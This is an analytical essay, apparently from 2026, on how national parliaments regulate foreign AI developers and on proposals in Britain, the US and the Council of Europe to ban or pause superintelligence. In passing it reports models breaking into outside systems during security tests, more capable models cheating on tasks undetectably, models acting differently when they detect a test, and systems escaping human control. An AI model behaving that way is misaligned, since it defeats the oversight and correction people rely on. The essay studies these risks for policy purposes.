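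Some of the proposals depend on where training takes place. The committee would give Australia's signals intelligence agency early access to models as a condition of training frontier models in the country. Its plan to pay authors is also limited to training done in Australia. A developer could avoid both by training in Texas, even if it used Australian novels. The committee suggests testing foreign laboratories' models through the international network of AI safety institutes, but that would need other governments' cooperation.

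The government had planned to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and expected parliament to pass it in early 2027. By early December, nothing had become law.

### Kenya

Kenya sent a senator, a member of the National Assembly and two officials to the Kuala Lumpur conference. The Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) records that the delegation's leader, Senator Enoch Wambua, wanted continuous training for members and staff so that parliament could keep up with AI. The delegation hoped that Kenya would stop being "a passive consumer of imported technologies" and help to shape the rules. But it recommended only that parliament note its report and carry out the conference's 13 recommendations. It did not say which ones Kenya should start with, who should do the work or what it would cost.

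Some participants in Kuala Lumpur feared a "two-tier" world in which rich parliaments use advanced tools while poorer ones fall further behind, or in which governments and companies take over decisions that slow parliaments fail to make. One session concluded that a parliament's progress depends on its priorities rather than its funding. This seems too optimistic, because the same session named skills as the real constraint, and a parliament has to pay the people who have them. Even in Ireland, a rich country, researchers had too little time to compare laws. Sharing research between parliaments would help, as would a standard briefing on each major model that any legislature could adapt.

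Kenya had no dedicated AI act when the delegation reported. In 2023 the Robotics Society of Kenya submitted a draft bill to the National Assembly that would have required people working in AI to get a licence, and many developers objected. The government published a national AI strategy in March 2025. The main binding law is the Data Protection Act of 2019, which also covers companies abroad that process the data of people in Kenya. Its maximum administrative fine is 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or 1 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

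Kenya's parliament has challenged a foreign technology company, with some success. In 2023 Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offered Kenyans cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. The scans were meant to prove that an online user was a person and not an AI. More than 300,000 people had signed up when the government suspended the project that August. A committee of the National Assembly investigated and recommended shutting it down. In May 2025 the High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected, because the project had not properly assessed the risks beforehand.

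### Which levers work on a distant developer?

A parliament's strongest source of influence is market access, because its country can threaten to block a service that a company wants to sell there. The threat is more effective in larger markets. If a safety law costs a developer $5 million a year in tests and legal work, the developer will probably comply in a country with a million subscribers paying $240 a year, where it earns $240 million. It will probably leave a country with 10,000 subscribers, where it earns $2.4 million at the same price.

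Regional blocs change this calculation. If ten countries of the second kind adopted the same rules and accepted the same test results, the company would pay $5 million once to keep $24 million in revenue. The EU works this way, and Ireland alone could not have won so much attention from Meta or OpenAI. Other blocs have much less power over companies. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is not binding, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has an AI Safety Network for sharing expertise. The Kuala Lumpur conference identified the lack of an agreed definition of an "AI incident" as one obstacle to a common approach. A company reporting to ten governments might have to apply ten different definitions.

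Requiring a company to have a local representative makes enforcement easier, but companies comply mainly because they could lose access to the market. In August 2024 X closed its office in Brazil after a dispute with a Supreme Court judge over blocking accounts. The judge ordered X to name a legal representative, and when it refused, he had the platform blocked across the country. To get the block lifted, X named a representative and paid its fines. It came back online on 8 October, after more than five weeks.

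Governments that buy a lot of AI can bargain through public procurement. In July 2025 Australia launched GovAI, a service that lets government agencies develop AI tools on an Australian platform. A central buyer can ask for safety evidence once for many departments, and it can probably change suppliers more easily than each department could alone. Countries that host data centres can also bargain over land and electricity. The Australian committee suggested that large projects might set aside some computing capacity for public use. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* welcomed the idea but proposed a firmer source of money, a 2.5 per cent levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators.

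By negotiating together, these countries would reach companies that none of them can reach alone. Naoise Ó Cearúil, who has chaired the Irish committee since June 2026, wants an international agreement on AI, which he compared with the treaties on nuclear energy, according to The Irish Times' *Europe at ‘critical moment’ to regulate AI* (2026). But such an agreement, like Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, would depend on the United States and China, and neither needs Ireland's or Kenya's permission to act.

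### Have any of these laws changed what developers do?

Data protection laws offer the best evidence so far, because many countries already had them when generative AI arrived. The table shows four cases in which a regulator acted against a developer based in another country.

| Country | Developer | What the regulator did | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | OpenAI | Ordered it to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, so ChatGPT went offline there | Added privacy notices, a way to object and age checks; returned in four weeks |
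| Ireland | Meta | Objected in 2024 to its plan to train AI on users' posts | Paused, then agreed to filter data and remove identifying details |
| Brazil | Meta | Suspended training on Brazilians' posts in July 2024, with a daily fine for disobeying | Gave clearer notice and an easier way to opt out; the regulator lifted the ban in August |
| South Korea | DeepSeek | Had its app removed from app stores in February 2025 over transfers of users' data | Revised its privacy policy; the app returned in April |

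So laws can bind distant developers, at least in large markets and on problems that a company can fix cheaply. All four developers changed their behaviour, and regulators settled three of the cases within about ten weeks. None of the orders concerned whether a model could help somebody hack a power station. The regulators could check a privacy notice themselves, but they would have needed the developers' help to judge a dangerous ability like that.

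Blocking a service also has limits. South Koreans who already had the DeepSeek app could keep using it, and anyone could download the company's open-weight models and run them without the app. The Irish commission has also found that people turn to data protection law for problems it handles poorly, such as intimate deepfakes, because that is the law available to them.

Governments can also retaliate on behalf of their companies. In July 2025, the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its treatment of American digital companies. That November, South Korea promised in a joint statement with the United States that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American firms. The promise does not prevent South Korea from enforcing its AI Basic Act, but it gives officials a reason to hesitate before making a large American developer the first company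 they fine.

### Do strict rules keep useful services out?

Companies have delayed products in places with stricter rules. Google released its Bard chatbot in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish regulator asked for more information on privacy. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 and launched it there the following March. In Brazil, Meta switched off its generative AI tools for several weeks during a dispute with the regulator.

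Delays like these do harm. The Australian government reports that 40 per cent of the country's small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, and a year without the best tools could put them behind foreign competitors. The harm may be greater in a country with few doctors or teachers, where a mediocre AI adviser might be the only adviser available. Ó Cearúil warned that countries which fall behind in AI "will stay behind". A small country also has more reason to worry than the EU, because a company is more likely to skip it altogether.

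Bard arrived in Europe two months late, and all the services in the table came back or stayed, so these cases do not support the stronger fear that regulation keeps services out for good. In some cases users also gained something from the delay, such as a way to keep their posts out of training data.

Countries that regulate AI lightly can also lose access to it. Australia had no frontier AI law in June 2026, when the American export controls cut its researchers off. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the parliamentary inquiry noted that the interruption was brief but that nobody could predict how long the next one would last. It recommended spending A$200 million a year for ten years on public computing, which would reduce Australia's dependence on foreign suppliers whatever safety rules the country adopted.

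A parliament worried that AI companies will withdraw their services could start with duties that take companies little effort. Frontier developers already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission and to California. Kenya or Brazil could require a copy of each report that concerns a model on sale there, along with the name of a person who must answer questions about it. Few companies would leave a market over such a small requirement. The country would still need a handful of specialists to interpret the reports for members of parliament.

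## Should parliaments ban or pause the most powerful AI?

Members learn of a danger from an incident report only after something has gone wrong. Some members think that will be too late for the most powerful AI. In 2026 they proposed outlawing superintelligence (AI that would exceed human abilities in all areas), pausing development until safety rules are ready, or letting ministers switch off a dangerous system in an emergency. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

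| Proposal | Sponsor | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red lines and a "super AI" moratorium | Council of Europe's Assembly | Ask governments to consider both | Resolution passed in June; governments need not reply |
| Ban on AI that could escape human control | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Add a ban to a wider AI bill, after consultation | Ministers' reply is overdue |
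| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Alex Sobel, Labour MP | Ban superintelligence and restrict the steps towards it | Very unlikely to pass |
| Shutdown amendments | Sobel, then Lord Clement-Jones | Let ministers switch off data centres or AI systems | Government opposes them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | In committee; lapses on 3 January |

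Bergamini's committee at the Council of Europe asked governments only to "consider" a moratorium, and set no length for it. It described "super" AI as surpassing human abilities, perhaps developing a consciousness of its own, and escaping control. There is no accepted test for consciousness in a machine, so officials couldn't use this description to decide which projects to stop.

The British human rights committee was firmer and wanted a ban in an Act of Parliament. Its chair, Sobel, had introduced his own bill six days before the committee reported, so the two proposals are not entirely independent.

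### The American bills

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Senate bill on 23 September, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had hired its staff and written safety rules.

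The ban on superintelligence would be permanent and would apply to AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compares with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

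The pause would reach far beyond the leading laboratories, because many models well behind the frontier are above the 10^25 threshold. It would apply to a hospital that fine-tuned a large open-weight model on its own records. The word "modify", read literally, might even stop a developer from fixing a fault in a model already on sale. The head of the new department could change the threshold each year, but only after the department had been set up. The pause has no end date, so a president could prolong it by never staffing the department.

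Critics also say the permanent ban is too broad. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Whether it does depends on what "most fields" means. Models now beat nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics but still fall short on the everyday research tasks that Epoch AI set them.

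Both versions of the bill went to committee and stayed there. Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency, and he plans to revive the bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill has little chance of becoming law under President Trump, whose administration has ruled out even compulsory licences for new models. Some members of Congress have been considering an AI Kill Switch Act, which was still at a very early stage in September, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

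### What happened to Sobel's bill?

Sobel introduced his bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP argue for a new law in a short speech. He warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They came from parties including Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

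They made up about one in 20 members of the two Houses. In July, Sobel had counted more than 125 parliamentarians who supported a call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. The ban may therefore have fewer supporters than regulation in general, although some of the 125 may not have seen the letter.

The House set the second reading of Sobel's bill for Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth of 28 private members' bills that day. Even the first, on second homes, stalled, according to ABC Money's *Second-home planning bill stalls at second reading* (2026), so Sobel's bill almost certainly got no debate. A bill that MPs do not reach can still go forward if nobody objects, but a single objection stops it, and the government opposed this one.

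The Commons has seven more Fridays for private members' bills, the last on 19 March 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 8th June 2026* (2026). On the later Fridays, bills at more advanced stages take priority. Unless ministers change their minds, Sobel's bill will lapse when the session ends.

### What would the British bill prohibit?

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill. The published text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would classify an AI system as superintelligent if it could cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not compare AI with human intelligence.

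This definition should last longer than a compute threshold, because the ability to defeat an army will be just as alarming in ten years. It also does not cover a program that plays chess or reads X-rays better than any person.

The disadvantage is that a prosecutor would have to prove in court that a model has this ability. A test can show that a model breaks into a practice network, but nobody can safely test whether it would defeat the British state. Most of the bill's practical effect would therefore come from its rules on "precursors", meaning the resources, abilities and research that could lead to superintelligence.

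| Precursor | What the draft covers | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and, where they know, for what purpose |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing weapons and other dangerous technology | Developers take set precautions against material improvement |
| Accelerants | AI research that AI systems carry out largely by themselves | Nobody may do it intentionally |

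Just as banks must report suspicious payments, any compute supplier, designated or not, would have to tell the government if it suspected that a customer was breaking the law. Inspectors could also test a company's AI system without letting the company watch, so that it couldn't train its next model to pass the same test.

An individual who developed a superintelligence, or intentionally let AI carry out AI research in the prohibited way, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

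One clause deals well with the pace of AI development because the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament the evidence behind the precautions and review that evidence at least every six months. The EU reviews its lists of banned and high-risk uses only once a year. But the draft contains mistakes that a committee would normally correct. For example, the clause that punishes companies for ignoring the precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

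### Would it apply to Mythos, or to a sealed laboratory?

Anthropic's Mythos is probably not a superintelligence under the draft, despite its hacking skills. It could help somebody attack a police network, but nobody has shown that it could defeat the police or the government. However, the main definition does not require a system to act on its own, so if a hostile state's hackers could paralyse several ministries with Mythos, a prosecutor might argue that the model "can cause" the damage.

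The rules on skills would matter more. Under the draft, a London company that tried to make a similar model better at hacking could commit the main offence, even if it wanted to find and repair flaws. Anthropic could carry on in the United States, because the draft covers only activities in Britain. British banks could also go on using Mythos, even though improving its hacking skills in Britain could be a crime, because the draft prohibits the use of a superintelligence but not of a model with dangerous skills.

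Suppose a British laboratory builds a system that beats human scientists in most fields, keeps it off the internet and uses it only to answer questions about new medicines. The American bill would ban it for surpassing people. Under the British bill, a court would have to decide whether to judge the sealed system or the model inside it, which a thief could copy and connect to the internet. The draft gives developers little credit for keeping a system sealed, because a court deciding whether a developer was reckless would consider precautions against creating a superintelligence but not those meant only to manage one. The laboratory would also face legal trouble if it had made the model better at designing chemical weapons on its own, which could easily happen in drug research.

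### Switching AI off in an emergency

In May 2026, before introducing his own bill, Sobel proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services from attack. The amendment would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it, including Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged a shutdown order in the High Court.

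The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June (TheyWorkForYou, *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)*, 2026), and it went to the Lords without this power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, then proposed a similar amendment in the Lords. The Cabinet Office rejected it, telling the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing AI elsewhere. According to Mondaq (2026), government opposition makes the power much less likely to become law soon.

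The government's answer is correct about AI in general, but the amendments dealt with particular machines in Britain. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, defended the Commons amendment with the example of attackers renting computers in a data centre near London. A minister could stop that attack without affecting AI anywhere else. The power would also cover copies of a model that its developer doesn't control, and OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted they cannot always switch off such copies.

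The amendment would be harder to carry out than its sponsors suggest. A data centre that hosts a dangerous system may also hold hospital records, so closing the whole building could do more harm than the attack. The right to challenge an order protects operators from a careless minister, but a court case might take days, and a program can copy itself in minutes. The most useful part of the amendment may be the equipment and drills, which would help operators disconnect one system and leave the rest running.

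Sobel's September bill contains a broader emergency power. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no rule. To renew the order, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament a statement of reasons, but MPs would not vote on the renewal, whereas the Coronavirus Act gave them a vote every six months.

### Why did members take up these ideas in 2026?

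ControlAI's campaign was well under way before the summer. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January. In the first, Lord Fairfax asked ministers to prevent its development in Britain and to seek an international ban, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). In the second, Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). ControlAI worked with Sobel on the May amendment and had a draft of his bill by that month.

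In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing security tests had broken into other organisations' systems. This gave the campaign evidence that members could explain to voters. The AI Security Institute also published research suggesting that more capable models may cheat on tasks in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging. By the end of November, Burnham had told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

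Some researchers give much more alarming warnings, including a 10 to 20 per cent chance that advanced AI will eventually wipe out humanity. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) notes that these are individual experts' estimates, not a scientific consensus. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate such a figure, so it is best read as a measure of how worried informed people are.

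A campaign group that helps write a bill deserves some of the suspicion that members direct at companies. Backbenchers have few staff and often rely on outsiders for drafting, but the group also chooses the definitions, and ControlAI wrote its definitions to make a ban look workable. ControlAI disclosed its role and has no AI products to sell, so its work is only partly comparable to corporate lobbying.

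### The companies' own calls to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, a few days after Sobel's speech. It came too late to have prompted the British bill, but it helped set the mood in which Sanders and Casar introduced theirs. On the day they announced it, technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

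In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include outside audits and limits on the speed of frontier development. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that Anthropic will delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on that model's successors. The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each level. They wanted shared standards so that the more cautious companies would not fall behind the others.

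These steps are modest compared with the bills. Six weeks is about a fifth of METR's doubling time and much shorter than the human rights committee's inquiry. The companies also expect to keep raising the limits as safety methods improve, whereas Sanders and Sobel want a permanent ban. Still, ministers have a harder time dismissing a speed limit as unrealistic when two of the leading developers are asking for one.

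### Is it too early for a ban?

The British minister Baroness Lloyd told a peer in November 2025 that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that the government must take the possibility seriously, according to Parallel Parliament. She added that existing rules applied to AI. A sceptical speaker in the Lords in February 2026 said most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and was more concerned about British AI firms in a "global battle" now. The speaker had co-founded an association of such firms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026).

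If superintelligence is 20 years away, Parliament would give up almost nothing by banning it today and would, unusually, have a law in place before the technology arrived. Collingridge's dilemma is mildest at this stage because no hospital or bank depends on superintelligence yet. Sobel told MPs that AI systems would never again be as weak as they are now.

The strongest argument against the bill as drafted is that its rules on precursors would apply immediately, to skills that current models already have, so companies would bear the cost however distant the danger. The case for accepting that cost depends on how much warning there would be. Parliament could wait and legislate when tests showed a problem if AI moved slowly from useful to dangerous, but a law that took a year to pass would come too late if AI systems began to improve one another within months. Ministers can't count on a long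 warning, because their own AI Security Institute is highly uncertain about the pace of progress.

The government called Sobel's bill the wrong approach but said it was exploring narrower action on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Ministers have not published those measures. Burnham has since said that humans must always retain control of AI. A system able to neutralise the government would break that principle, so he and Sobel now disagree more about whether to make building one a crime than about the aim.

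### Would developers simply go abroad?

Among the leading developers, a British ban would mainly affect Google DeepMind, which could move its riskiest work from London to California. If it did, Britain would lose jobs and expertise, and the world would be no safer.

Sobel answers that the ban is a first step. His bill would require ministers to seek a worldwide prohibition, hold at least one ministerial meeting on it every six months, and report to Parliament each year. A government that has outlawed something at home can ask with more conviction that others do the same. But ministers would only have to try, and Britain has little to offer the United States or China in exchange for stopping.

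An American ban would have far more effect, but a one-year pause in the United States alone might let Chinese developers catch up. They might need longer than a year, because part of their progress comes from copying stronger American models. President Xi has said that AI must remain under human control, but his foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's first essay as "fearmongering", which does not suggest that China is ready to negotiate a pause.

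### Could anyone check that a pause was working?

Any agreement between rivals depends on inspection. Compute is the easiest thing to inspect because large training runs need chips that governments can count and data centres that satellites can see. How well inspection works depends on where the compute limit is set. The Sanders bill sets it at 10^25 operations, which 1,000 Nvidia H100s would reach in about 290 days if each ran at about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Those chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, and a foreign inspector might never find them. A run a hundred times larger would take the same 1,000 chips nearly 80 years. To finish it in 290 days, a developer would need 100,000 chips and well over 100 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide.

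A treaty could therefore cover the very largest training runs with some confidence, but not every run above 10^25 operations. Even this check weakens as developers learn to get the same ability from less compute. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold, eventually to runs too small for them to detect.

An AI model's skills are much harder to inspect than chips. A company can train a model on harmless-looking programming exercises and find that it has also become better at breaking into computers. Only a test of the finished model would reveal this, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

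### What would people lose?

Sobel accepts that AI promises great benefits for science and medicine, but argues that superintelligence is a separate matter. Much of the benefit would come from models well short of superintelligence, and his bill would let people keep using today's models. But useful and dangerous abilities often grow together. A model that is better at finding software flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. If British developers could not improve this ability in their models, British defenders would depend on foreign models, and the United States has already cut off access to some of those once.

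The American pause would have greater drawbacks because it would stop the release of all new models above the threshold for an unknown period, delaying any medical or scientific work that depended on them. Supporters would reply that patients can wait a year for a better model, while nobody can undo a loss of control. The delay is reasonable if the pause is short and researchers use it to make progress on safety, but not if it drags on because a department can't hire staff.

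Companies would presumably keep buying chips during a temporary pause, so when it ended, developers could start much larger training runs than before and make up the lost progress in one jump. To avoid this, the pause would also have to limit the building of data centres, or raise the permitted size of training runs gradually.

### Would a pause protect the leading companies?

Members who worry about the power of a few companies have reason to be wary when those companies ask for limits. A pause on training would leave the leading American developers with the best models on sale, while their smaller rivals could not lawfully train anything better. The leaders could use the compute freed by the pause to serve more customers. OpenAI has complained that caution puts companies at a disadvantage to bolder competitors, and a rule for everybody would also remove that disadvantage.

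A ban that sets a permanent ceiling on AI abilities could reduce concentration more than a pause, because companies that are behind could keep improving until they reached the ceiling too, shrinking the leaders' advantage. Open-weight models would speed this up, at least for abilities below the ceiling. But a ban would also give great power to the officials who set the ceiling.

Limits on automated research would most constrain the company with the best model, because it has the most to gain from letting that model design its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a mild, voluntary limit of this kind. Sobel's draft would require a person to specify or approve the research plans before each important stage. Parliament could adopt just that rule without first agreeing on what superintelligence is.
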